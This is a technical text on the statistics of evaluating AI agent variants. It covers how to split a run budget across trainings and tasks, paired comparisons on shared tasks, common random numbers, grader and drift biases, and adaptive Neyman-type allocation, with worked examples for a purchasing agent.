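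Let a training cost *c*ₜ and a run cost *c*ᵣ, and let the team run each trained model *m* times, always on new tasks. *S* models then cost *S*(*c*ₜ + *m* *c*ᵣ). If σ_b is the SD between the means of models with different seeds and σ_w the SD of runs within one model, the variance of the average is (σ_b² + σ_w²/*m*)/*S*. Multiplying cost by variance removes *S*:

(*c*ₜ + *m* *c*ᵣ)(σ_b² + σ_w²/*m*) = *c*ₜσ_b² + *c*ᵣσ_w² + *m* *c*ᵣσ_b² + *c*ₜσ_w²/*m*

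Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One rises with *m* and the other falls, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

*m* = √((*c*ₜ / *c*ᵣ) × (σ_w² / σ_b²))

Suppose that training a new model for B uses as much of the budget as 50 runs. With σ_w = 20 and σ_b = 4, the best number of runs per training is √(50 × 400/16) ≈ 35. A larger budget should go to more trainings, each still with about 35 runs. The table shows what the team could do with a budget worth 1,000 runs.

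| Trainings | Runs per training | Standard error of B's average ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 150 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 33 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 12 | 1.76 |
| 18 | 5 | 2.31 |

Training a single model and testing it exhaustively is the only really bad plan. Near the optimum, the exact number of runs per training matters little, so the team doesn't need to know the two SDs exactly. Misjudging σ_b by a factor of two in either direction raises the variance by only 12%. If each training used 100 times as much of the budget, the best number of runs per training would be ten times as high, about 350.

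Claims about training methods cost much more to test than claims about single models. An interval of ± $2 for the difference between one model of A and one of B took about 770 runs of each, or 1,540 in total. If A's training varies as much as B's, estimating the effect of the extra data with the same precision takes about 52 trainings with the data and 52 without, at a cost of almost 9,000 runs. When the two methods vary by different amounts, the best way to divide the money between them is Neyman allocation with σ_b√*c*ₜ + σ_w√*c*ᵣ in place of the SD.

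The interval-width rule can badly misallocate runs here. Suppose the team has trained one model of B and computes an interval for the training method's average, with the seed variance included. However many runs it adds, the interval can't become narrower than ± 1.96 × $4 = ± $7.84. E, the noisiest variant, reaches that width after about 100 runs. From then on B always has the widest interval, so it gets every remaining run, and these runs narrow its interval by almost nothing. If the team leaves out the seed variance, B's interval does shrink, but it then applies only to that one model, not to the method. The team can use the rule to see which variant is uncertain, but it has to decide separately whether to add a run or train another model.

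### How much trainings differ

How much the seed term matters depends on what the team measures. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 image generators with the same recipe but different seeds, and scored each one ten times on fresh samples. The score, FID, measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. Its SD was 0.438 between models and 0.137 between samplings of one model, so retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as resampling did. Even if training a model used 1,000 times as much of the budget as scoring it once, the formula would give only about ten scorings per model.

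Language models can show the same pattern. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning (further training) repeated with only the seed changed. Results varied between training runs by roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote for the choice of test questions.

Reveron-Fonseca measured all four components in one experiment. Two kinds of small neural network, one with a memory and one without, learned to find a ball on a grid while seeing only the nearby squares. Each kind was trained 30 times, and every trained network attempted the same 64 maps three more times after its first test. The networks with memory succeeded 84% of the time and those without succeeded 59% of the time. Evaluation noise made up 25% of the variance in this gap across training seeds. Detecting a true gap of 5 points would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per network and 36 with three,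 because extra evaluations reduce only the evaluation noise.

Results differed for other summaries of the same trainings, such as a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance of this verdict, and using three evaluations cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46. For claims about new maps, the map term must be added to the sum. An interval of ± 5 points for the gap would then require 178 seeds instead of 21, so it makes more sense to add maps.

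Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, that evaluation noise can look like a difference between training runs. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with five different seeds and listed the problems that each model solved at most 10% of the time. With 32 attempts per problem, the lists from two seeds had an overlap of 0.751, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists from the same model, each based on separate attempts, had an overlap of only 0.798. Repeating the evaluation without retraining therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds (0.202 out of 0.249).

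Both the verdict and the lists turn a success rate into a yes or no, so a few lucky attempts can change the result for any case near the threshold. A team that reports such labels will probably need many more runs per model than a team that reports averages. Chakma and colleagues project that reaching an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

Seeds also matter when the model's weights stay fixed. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studies methods that improve an agent automatically by rewriting its prompts, notes or software over several rounds. Each repetition of such a method produces a different agent, just as each training produces a different model. Zeng, Lan and colleagues repeated seven methods 1,030 times in total and evaluated each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. To estimate the variance between repetitions, they took the variance of the agents' average scores and subtracted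 the evaluation noise remaining in those averages, which would otherwise look like real differences between the agents.

In the surveyed papers, a new method typically beat its best competitor by 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 5 repetitions of each method on one benchmark, 10 and 19 on two others, and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Only 6 of the 171 published results averaged over more than one repetition. With one repetition per method, a comparison of four methods on Terminal-Bench would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

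### Estimating seed variance from a few trainings

Few teams can train enough models to measure the seed variance well. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses the spread of six trainings of a speech model to calculate how many trainings a comparison needs, and warns that the results are accurate only to an order of magnitude. For bell-shaped results, a 95% interval for an SD estimated from six trainings runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The number of trainings needed depends on the square of the SD, so the upper limit for that number is about 15 times the lower one, which supports the warning. The choice of how many runs to do per training is much less sensitive to errors in the SD, because the best number depends on the SD rather than its square, and a number near the best one works almost as well.

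A team with many variants can pool their results to estimate the seed variance. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 combinations of training choices, 15 of them trained twice and one trained five times. For a combination trained twice, half the squared difference between the two results is an estimate of the seed variance. Each such estimate is very imprecise, but pooling all 15 with the estimate from the five trainings is about as informative as training a single variant 20 times. Pooling assumes that the seed variance is the same for every variant and that the trainings are independent, and two trainings per variant are too few to check this.

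Having very few trainings also limits how low a test's p-value can be. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), all three trainings of one method beat all three trainings of another, but an exact two-sided rank test, which uses only the order of the results, still gave a p-value of 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20. With four trainings of each method, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

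## Testing variants on the same tasks

So far each run of the purchasing agent has used its own task. If A happens to get easier tasks than C, C's new prompt looks less useful than it is. The team can remove much of this error by running both variants on the same tasks and subtracting the outcomes task by task, which is called *pairing*. Each variant attempts each task only once, so the earlier advice to prefer new tasks over repeats still holds.

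The allocation formulas above assume independent results, so they must change when variants share tasks. Some shared influences other than the tasks, such as a grader that overrates long answers, may not cancel at all when one variant's score is subtracted from another's.

### The variance of a paired difference

The *correlation* *r* measures how closely two variants' outcomes rise and fall together from task to task. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose the variants have *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, and *m* of their tasks are the same. The difference between their averages then has a variance of

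σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂ − 2*r*σ₁σ₂*m*/(*n*₁*n*₂)

The first two terms are the formula for independent runs. The third is twice the covariance of the two averages. Each shared task contributes *r*σ₁σ₂/(*n*₁*n*₂) to that covariance.

For A and C with 200 shared tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is 2 + 4.5 − 3 = 3.5. The standard error falls from 2.55 to 1.87. Reaching 1.87 with separate tasks would take about 371 runs of each variant. The team can calculate this standard error without estimating *r* by dividing the SD of the 200 task-by-task differences, here about $26.50, by √200.

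Run noise limits the correlation because it is independent between variants, even on the same task. If differences between tasks make up 75% of each variant's variance, as in the example for B, the correlation can't exceed 0.75. The limit is much lower for agents that often pass a task on one run and fail it on another. The correlation can also be negative, if one variant does best on the tasks where the other does worst. Pairing then makes the estimated difference less precise.

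### When equal pairs are best

Neyman allocation gives more runs to the noisier variant, but those extra runs have no partner. The number of shared tasks can't exceed the smaller of *n*₁ and *n*₂, so *m*/(*n*₁*n*₂) is at best 1 divided by the larger. If σ₂ is the larger SD and the second variant gets at least as many runs as the first, the variance becomes

σ₁²/*n*₁ + (σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)/*n*₂

This is again a sum of terms *a*/*n*, so the best numbers of runs are proportional to √*a*. The second variant should get more runs only if σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂ is greater than σ₁². Otherwise the team should run both variants equally often on the same tasks. Equal pairs are therefore best when

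*r* ≥ (σ₂² − σ₁²) / (2σ₁σ₂)

The table gives this threshold for each comparison with A. It also gives the standard errors with 200 runs per variant if every correlation with A is 0.5.

| Variant compared with A | Standard error, separate tasks ($) | Standard error, shared tasks ($) | Correlation above which equal pairs are best |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (training data) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C (system prompt) | 2.55 | 1.87 | 0.42 |
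| D (safeguard) | 1.58 | 1.22 | 0.75 |
| E (agent software) | 3.16 | 2.45 | 0.75 |

*Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Correlated Sampling* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2004) derives the same condition for two simulated designs, written as 2*r* ≥ *c* − 1/*c*, where *c* is the larger SD divided by the smaller. For A and C, *c* is 1.5 and the threshold is again 0.42. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Simulation Allocation for Determining the Best Design* (2007), two positively correlated designs should get the same number of runs unless one has a much larger variance.

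Suppose the team has 400 runs for A and C. Running both on the same 200 tasks gives a variance of 3.5 for the estimated difference. The Neyman split of 160 and 240 gives 3.75, even if all of A's tasks are among C's. Applying the interval-width rule to the two averages gives 123 runs of A and 277 of C, with a variance of 4.33. An allocation designed for independent runs can therefore be worse than an equal split. For A and E, the correlation of 0.5 is below the threshold, so the best split is unequal, but using 166 runs of A and 234 of E lowers the variance only from 6.0 to 5.8.

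Extra runs can even make the comparison less precise. If the team has 200 pairs of A and C and adds 100 runs of A on new tasks, the variance of the simple difference rises from 3.5 to 3.83. A's average now includes tasks that C was not run on, so less of the luck in C's tasks cancels. The variance rises whenever the covariance is more than half the variance of the variant that gets the extra runs. The team can avoid this by leaving the unpaired runs out of the comparison, or by using them to correct C's average, as explained below.

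### Several variants on one list of tasks

With five variants, the simplest paired plan runs all of them on the same 200 tasks. If the other variants' results each have a correlation of 0.5 with A's, the variances of the four differences add up to 13.0. The best allocation on separate tasks gave 19.6, so pairing helps more here than all the earlier adjustments to the number of runs. Adjusting the number of runs as well as pairing lowers the total only slightly, to about 11.9 at best, with 233 runs of A, 183 of B, 233 of C, 92 of D and 259 of E.

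Fu and colleagues treated a different goal, the highest chance of picking the best design. Their approximation for many designs starts from the gap between the best mean and each rival's mean, divided by the standard error of that difference. It requires this ratio to be the same for every rival, so that no comparison is much weaker than the others. A second equation fixes the runs of the best design:

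*N*(best) = √(sum over rivals of (*a*/*b*) × *N*(rival)²)

Here *a* is the variance of the best design and *b* is the variance of the rival, with twice the covariance between the two designs subtracted from the variance of whichever design has more runs. Without correlation, the equation reduces to the usual OCBA rule. If the correlation is so high that the equation has no solution, the method uses equal allocation.

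The test of the method used ten designs with somewhat different variances and a budget of 500 runs. It began with ten runs of each design to estimate means, variances and correlations. The table shows how often each plan picked the best design.

| Correlation between designs | Equal allocation | Allocation that ignores correlation | Allocation that allows for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 65.3% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
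| 0 | 66.7% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| 0.9 | 95.7% | 82.7% | 95.7% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the allocation that ignored the correlation picked the wrong design four times as often as equal allocation did. A team that tests closely related variants on the same tasks should therefore check the correlation before applying a formula that assumes independent runs.

### Common random numbers

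Testing variants on the same tasks doesn't remove other sources of randomness. If the purchasing agent works in a simulated market, the simulator also randomly draws prices, delivery times and suppliers' replies. Simulation researchers use the same random draws for each alternative, a method called *common random numbers*. The variance formula is the same as for shared tasks, and the gain again depends on the correlation between the variants' results.

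The usual way to do this is to give both simulations the same random seed. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why this often fails. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs a random draw. In their example, one scenario of a disease simulation includes a vaccine that has no effect. The program still makes an extra draw for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, so every later event gets a different number, and infections and recoveries differ between the two scenarios.

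The same problem would arise in the purchasing test. If C sends one more message to a supplier than A does, and the simulator draws the reply at random, the extra draw changes all later prices. Buffalo and colleagues avoid this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "price of paper from supplier 12 on day 3", instead of from the order of the draws. Both variants then face the same price on that day, whatever they did before. Randomness in events that occur for only one variant still can't cancel when the variants are compared.

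*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports a similar method that ties random numbers to individual people in disease models. The gains were larger in small populations but persisted with 10,000 simulated people.

Even in a fixed environment, the AI model's output can vary between runs. Sharing a seed for token sampling helps only while two runs remain nearly identical, and agent runs diverge early. In one case from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of the same model matched for only 93 tokens, and only one solved the task. Runs of variants with different prompts or weights are even less likely to match for long.

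*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a better way to share sampling noise between models. Every possible next token gets a random bonus that is the same for both models, and each model picks the token with the highest sum of log-probability and bonus. Each model's answers keep their usual distribution, but two models with similar probabilities tend to pick the same token.

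On multiple-choice questions about computer science, this method needed 40% fewer samples to compare two Llama models of different sizes with the same error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. The method needs access to token probabilities and, in its basic form, models with the same vocabulary. It leaves the difference between two average scores unchanged but changes the share of comparisons that one model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that this can change a ranking of more than two models.

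Training seeds can be paired too. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the training goal and the outcome. In one comparison, basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018 without it, which includes zero.

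Sharma's likely explanation is that the seed determined which of a few kinds of tax policy the training settled on, and basic income only slightly adjusted that policy. The benefit may not carry over to B, because extra training data can change the order of all the examples and break the link between two trainings with the same seed.

### What a selection procedure has to estimate

Picking the best of five independent variants requires estimates of five means and five SDs. If the variants share tasks, it also requires estimates of ten correlations, one for each pair. The correlation estimates are rough at first. With 20 shared tasks, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.5 falls between about 0.33 and 0.67 two times out of three. For A and C, that range includes the threshold of 0.42, but the choice hardly matters there, because even if the true correlation were 0.33, equal pairs would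 raise the variance by less than 1% over the best split.

Görder and Kolonko (2018), in *Ranking and Selection*, assume normally distributed outcomes and estimate the means, variances and correlations together. Every variant first attempts the same initial tasks. The procedure then allocates a fixed number of runs per round, updates the probability that each variant beats each of the others, and stops when the final choice is likely enough to be right.

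Giving every variant the tasks in the same order is useful with any allocation of runs. Each variant starts at the top of one list and takes the next task whenever it gets another run. Two variants with 150 and 230 runs therefore share exactly 150 tasks, the most possible.

The same estimates turn unpartnered runs into information about the other variants. Suppose A has attempted 300 tasks and C only the first 200. If A averaged $62 on those 200 and $60 on all 300, the first 200 were probably easier than usual, and C's average is probably too high as well. The correction is

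C's estimate = C's average + β × (A's average on all its tasks − A's average on the shared tasks)

where β is the correlation times C's SD divided by A's, here 0.5 × 30/20 = 0.75. C's average therefore falls by $1.50. With this correction the 100 extra runs of A lower the variance of the difference slightly, from 3.50 to 3.46, instead of raising it to 3.83. The formula is exact only for known variances and correlations, so Görder and Kolonko insert estimates and rely on simulations to show that the resulting errors stay within the intended limits.

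*Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification* (Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen, 2023) gives a procedure that runs all remaining variants on each new task and tracks the variance of the difference between each pair's results, so it doesn't need to estimate the correlations separately. It rules out a variant as soon as another is clearly better. The number of tasks this takes depends on the variance of the difference divided by the square of the gap between the two variants' means.

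As a result, comparing a weak variant with one other than the best can sometimes rule it out in fewer tasks. Suppose a weak variant trails the best one by 0.2 SDs and their outcomes are unrelated. The weak variant trails a third variant by 0.1 SDs, but the difference between those two has an SD of 0.1. By the ratio above, comparing the weak variant with the best one takes 50 times as many tasks as comparing it with the third. The procedure therefore keeps running variants for a while after ruling them out, because they may help to rule out others.

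Saad and colleagues' method needs no prior knowledge of the correlations, but it does need results from several variants on the same task. *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gupta, Joshi and Yağan, 2021) covers cases where that is impossible, such as when a website shows each visitor only one advertisement. The experimenter then has to use expert knowledge or earlier surveys to set limits on how well one option is likely to do given the result of another. A team testing software agents can usually reset the task and run it again with another variant, so it rarely needs such assumptions.

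### How much pairing gains in practice

If two variants' scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. Miller recommended pairing for language-model tests in 2024 and illustrated it with a correlation of 0.5. The paper's formula gives a reduction of one half in that case, from 1/6 to 1/12, though the paper states it as one third through an arithmetic error. The correlations of 0.37 to 0.64 in its sample table are for fictional models, so they aren't evidence of what to expect.

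*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports data from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's scores. If the two models have equal variances, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores.

Pairing also makes repeats more useful on a fixed benchmark. It removes much of the variation between tasks but leaves the run noise, which repeats can reduce. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models that score around 50% on it have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

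The gains from pairing are smaller for some sets of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends pairing to more than two models by fitting one statistical model to all the scores. Each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the AI model, an effect of the question and a remainder. For six small language models on 1,497 shared questions, this method gave a standard error of 0.0130 for a difference in accuracy.

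A first analysis included an effect for each subject but not for each question, and its standard error was 0.0157. All the models answered the same questions in every subject, so the subject effects did little to make the comparisons more precise. Adding the question effects lowered the variance by 31%. It also strengthened the test for any difference among the six models, raising the F statistic from 2.90 to 4.45. But 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

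The gain also shrinks as a change alters behaviour more. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 image classifiers on clean and altered versions of the same pictures. They compared each classifier with itself, much as the purchasing team compares one model with and without a new prompt. For digital changes such as added noise, the variance of the paired difference in accuracy was 0.32 times the unpaired variance. The ratio was 0.55 for pictures photographed from a screen and 0.87 for pictures photographed from prints.

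Under the most extreme print conditions it reached 0.98, because the classifiers got nearly everything wrong and their results on the clean pictures no longer predicted anything. In the purchasing example, this suggests a high correlation between A and a lightly changed variant, and a lower one between A and E, whose new software lets it work in different ways. E is also the noisiest variant, so it probably needs the most runs even after pairing.

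### Shared errors that may not cancel

A narrow paired interval shows that the measured difference between variants would be about the same on other tasks, but that difference could still be wrong, because subtraction doesn't remove errors that affect one variant more than another.

Suppose a language model grades the purchasing runs and overstates every outcome by $5. Both averages rise by $5, so the difference between them stays correct. The error also cancels if the grader misreads a task's invoice in the same way for every variant. But if it overstates C's outcomes by $3 because C's records describe long negotiations, C's advantage appears to be $9 instead of $6. Running more tasks only narrows the interval around that wrong value. An error that applies to all variants alike can also distort the difference. If the grader counts only 80% of every outcome's value, C's advantage shrinks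 to $4.80.

*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses exact cancellation to reduce grading costs. When two versions of a model give the same response to a prompt, the response's score drops out of their difference, so it doesn't need to be graded. In tests on two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the scores still needed after reusing stored ones. A team still needs these scores if it also wants to know how good a version is in absolute terms. The method's error estimates also treat each stored score as fixed, so they leave out the variation that would appear if the grader scored the same response again.

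An automatic grader can look accurate on single runs and still be poor at comparing variants. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) examines evaluations that combine a few human scores with many automatic ones. The automatic scores usually correlated less with the difference between two systems' human scores than with each system's own human scores. The purchasing team should therefore have people score both variants' runs on a random sample of tasks and test whether the grader's average error is the same for both.

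Changes in a hosted service can distort comparisons between variants tested at different times. Suppose the provider alters the model after the first week and every variant's outcomes fall by $4. If the team tests A in the first week and C in the second, C's advantage appears to be $2 instead of $6. If it runs both variants on each task at about the same time, in random order, the change affects both and cancels out. A change that affects one variant more doesn't cancel out, for example if slower responses make only E's long runs time out. The measured difference is then an average over two versions of the service, and the team should report the two periods separately.

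Adaptive allocation makes drift more dangerous because it changes the mix of variants over time. Suppose the team gives A and E 200 runs each in the first week, finds E's interval the widest, and gives E another 200 in the second week. E's average falls by $2 because half of its runs took place after the change, so its true advantage of $3 over A appears to be $1. To prevent this, the team can include runs of A in every later batch, calculate the difference within each batch, and combine the differences. This requires extra baseline runs that the team would not make if it followed the interval-width rule alone.

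Variants built from one trained checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) share any good or bad luck in its training. If the model used by A, C, D and E is $4 better than the average model trained the same way, and this luck adds the same amount to each variant's average, the differences between the four averages don't change. Sharing a checkpoint is therefore an advantage when the claim is about this one model.

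A claim about future models is less certain than one about the tested model, because the prompt may help some models more than others. Suppose its benefit varies between retrained models with an SD of $3. With one model and 200 paired tasks, the standard error of the average benefit is then √(3.5 + 9) = 3.54, compared with 1.87 for the tested model alone. Spreading the 200 pairs over five separately trained models, with 40 tasks each, lowers it to √(3.5 + 9/5) = 2.30. The team should test each model both with and without the prompt, so that differences in the models' general quality still cancel out.

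If A and B are trained separately, testing them on the same tasks doesn't cancel any of the randomness from their training. If the team instead makes B by training A's checkpoint further, B shares the randomness from A's training, but the further training adds more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares two models that were trained from the same checkpoint and tested on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They differed by 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone, and by 3.5 after averaging each model's results over five successive checkpoints. This is strong evidence that one model was better than the other, but not that its training method was better.

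## Running a pilot and updating the allocation

All these formulas use each variant's SD, which the team doesn't know before it runs any tests. It can estimate the SDs from the first part of the budgeted runs and use those estimates to divide the rest. If the variants share tasks, the team also has to estimate the correlations from the first runs. The examples below use separate tasks to keep the arithmetic short.

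### The two-stage procedure

A two-stage plan has four steps:

1. Run every variant equally often on randomly drawn tasks. This is the pilot.
2. Estimate each variant's variance by adding up the squared deviations from its pilot average and dividing by the number of runs minus one. The square root is the estimated SD.
3. Put the estimated SDs into the formula for the chosen goal, using the whole budget, to get a target for each variant.
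4. Subtract the runs already done and carry out the remainder. A variant that is already past its target gets no more, and the others share what is left in the same proportions.

Suppose the purchasing team makes 20 runs of each variant, and the estimated SDs for A to E are $17, $23, $28, $12 and $45 instead of the true $20, $20, $30, $10 and $40. The team wants to minimize the total variance of the four differences from A, so A's SD counts double. The targets are therefore 239, 162, 197, 85 and 317 runs, including the 20 pilot runs of each variant. This allocation gives a total variance of 19.96, compared with 19.6 if the team had known the true SDs and 23.0 with equal allocation.

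So errors of 7% to 20% in the SDs increase the variance by less than 2%, which is typical for bell-shaped outcomes. The expected increase is roughly the squared relative error of an SD estimate times one minus the sum of the squared ideal shares. For 20 runs, the first factor is 0.16² = 0.026. The second is 0.77 here, so the expected increase is about 2%.

The same pilot does much worse if the team wants five equally precise averages, the goal of the interval-width rule. Runs are then proportional to variance, which doubles the relative errors in the SD estimates, and the allocation is judged by its least precise average. The pilot underestimated A's SD, so A gets 77 runs instead of 118, and its squared standard error is 5.2 instead of 3.4, or 53% higher. A team with this goal should update its estimates as runs come in.

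Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, work out when a two-stage plan beats equal allocation for normally distributed outcomes. Their goal is the lowest sum of squared errors over all the averages, for which runs should be proportional to SD. With *K* variants and *P* pilot runs in total, the plan is at least as good as equal allocation if

(1 + *K*/*P*) × √((*P* − *K*)/(*P* − 3*K*)) ≤ (*K* − 1)*V* / (*S*² − *V*)

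where *S* is the sum of the SDs and *V* the sum of the variances. The left side falls towards 1 as the pilot grows, and the right side exceeds 1 by more when the SDs differ more. For the purchasing agent with 100 pilot runs, the two sides are 1.11 and 1.24, so the plan wins. By their exact condition, even eight pilot runs per variant would be enough. But if the five SDs ranged only from $18 to $22, no pilot within the budget would be large enough.

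Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, reach a similar conclusion for two groups without assuming normal outcomes. They analyze the case where the pilot stays small as the rest of the experiment grows, and find that Neyman allocation based on such a pilot can be worse than an equal split if the SDs are similar or the outcomes are heavy-tailed.

### Updating after every run

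The interval-width rule can also run continuously, with new estimates after each run. In its plain form it has a serious flaw, because a variant whose variance is underestimated may not get the runs needed to correct the estimate. An overestimate corrects itself because the variant gets more runs. Suppose the team starts with two runs of each variant, and E's happen to end at $61 and $63. The estimated SD is $1.41 and the standard error is $1. E gets no more runs until every other average has an estimated standard error that low, which would take about 400 runs of A, 400 of B, 900 of C and 100 of D. The budget runs out first, so E, the noisiest variant, ends the experiment with two runs.

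The algorithms of Carpentier and colleagues fix this by using an upper confidence bound on the variance, a value that the true variance is unlikely to exceed. The simpler of their two algorithms needs outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It runs each variant twice, and from then on it always runs the variant with the largest value of

(*s*² + 3√(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))) / *n*

where *s*² is the estimated variance, *n* the variant's number of runs so far, and δ a small error probability that depends on the budget. Without the added square-root term, this would be the plain interval-width rule. The term is large for a variant with few runs, so an unlucky start can't exclude it for long.

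Carpentier and colleagues prove a limit on the *excess error*, which is the largest expected squared error among the averages minus its value under the ideal allocation. With a budget of *N* runs, the excess shrinks like *N*^(−3/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The ideal error shrinks like 1/*N*, so the excess as a fraction of the ideal error shrinks like 1/√*N*, and quadrupling the budget roughly halves that fraction.

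This guarantee is useful only for large budgets. With 1,000 runs and an ideal share of only 3% for D, the bound on the excess is above 20, even though a squared error can't exceed 1. The safety term is also very large. After 200 runs of a variant it is still 0.62, while the variance of an outcome between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. The algorithm, used exactly as published, would divide the purchasing team's 1,000 runs almost equally.

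Their other algorithm adds the safety margin to the SD and then squares the sum, which wastes fewer runs on variants that hardly vary. For normal outcomes, its guarantee doesn't get worse when one variant's ideal share is tiny. In a simulation with two normal variants, it did about as well as an older algorithm that uses plain variance estimates but gives each variant at least √*N* runs (about 32 out of 1,000).

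The algorithm performed worse when outcomes had only two values. If a variant's true pass rate is 50%, its estimated variance is highest when its observed pass rate is also 50%, so the algorithm adds runs when the estimate is most accurate and they are least needed. When chance moves the observed rate away from 50%, the estimated variance falls and the variant gets fewer runs.

No updating rule can avoid all loss. Aznag and colleagues measure a plan by its widest interval and prove a lower limit on the relative loss for any family of outcome distributions with finite variance. For *K* variants and *N* runs, the limit is of order √(*K*/*N*), multiplied by factors that depend on how the variances are spread across the variants and how hard they are to learn. For five variants and 1,000 runs, √(*K*/*N*) is 0.07. The best rule known, which also uses upper bounds on the variance, comes within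 a logarithmic factor of the limit in many cases, but a gap remains when one variant has most of the variance.

The number of runs needed to estimate a variance depends on how the outcomes are distributed. For a variant that passes 99% of its tasks, estimating the variance to a given relative precision takes almost 50 times as many runs as it does for normally distributed outcomes, because nearly all the information comes from the rare failures.

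### Adaptive Neyman allocation for two variants

Much of the recent theory is about comparing just two variants. *Adaptive Neyman allocation* picks the variant for each run at random, with a probability that depends on earlier outcomes and should approach the Neyman share. Because the probabilities are known, the analyst can correct for them.

Let π be the probability of choosing D rather than A for a given run. The simplest estimator of the difference between D and A, named after Horvitz and Thompson, counts a run of D as its outcome divided by π, counts a run of A as minus its outcome divided by 1 − π, and averages these values over all runs. It is unbiased however the probabilities change during the experiment. But it is a poor choice for the purchasing agent, because its variance depends on the average squared outcome, which reflects the mean as well as the spread. With 1,000 runs, its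 variance would be 14.9 at best, compared with 0.9 for the ordinary difference between averages.

The *augmented* estimator removes most of this extra variance. It subtracts the variant's average over earlier runs from each new outcome before dividing by the probability, then adds back the difference between the two earlier averages. As those averages become accurate, its variance per run approaches

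*f*(π) = σ(D)²/π + σ(A)²/(1 − π)

which is the quantity that Neyman allocation minimises. *Neyman regret* is the total of *f*(π) − *f*(π*) over all runs, where π* is the ideal share, plus any loss from inaccurate averages. Dividing it by *N*² gives the excess variance of the final estimate. If the regret grows like log *N*, the relative loss shrinks like log *N*/*N*. If the regret grows like √*N*, the relative loss shrinks only like 1/√*N*. Apart from a slowly growing factor, that is the rate of Clip-OGD, an algorithm that Dai, Gradu and Harshaw published in 2023.

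*Logarithmic Neyman Regret for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* (Neopane, Ramdas and Singh, 2024) achieves the faster rate with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, assuming independent outcomes between 0 and 1. Its algorithm uses the estimated ideal share but keeps each variant's probability above ½*t*^(−1/3) at run *t*, which is 5% at run 1,000. Without this minimum, if the first outcomes were 0 for one variant and 1 for the other, the variant that scored 0 would never be run again. In simulations the algorithm beat a two-stage plan, but that plan's pilot had only *N*^(1/3) runs, or 10 out of 1,000.

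Neopane, Ramdas and Singh later switched to the augmented estimator and a more cautious rule in *Optimistic Algorithms for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* (2025). They compute a confidence interval for the ideal share and use the value in it closest to one half, so the experiment keeps an equal split until the interval excludes one half. They chose this rule because giving too few runs to the less variable variant raises the variance more than giving it too many. If the noisier variant's ideal share is 90%, a share of 82% raises the variance by 4%, while 98% raises it by 33%. In simulated pass/fail experiments with few runs, the new rule reduced the error by 10% to 15% compared with a rule based on a fixed minimum share. The difference became negligible as the number of runs approached 2,000.

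Both papers assume that the outcomes' means and variances stay the same throughout. Other designs allow for drift by treating the outcomes as a fixed list in arbitrary order. *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (Noarov, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) gets close to the faster rate in that setting, but assumes that the experimenter knows a minimum size for the outcomes. A task on which both variants score zero breaks this assumption, so the method rarely suits pass/fail tests. Chen and colleagues drop the assumption and use the augmented estimator with information about each task. They prove that 1/√*N* is then the best possible rate.

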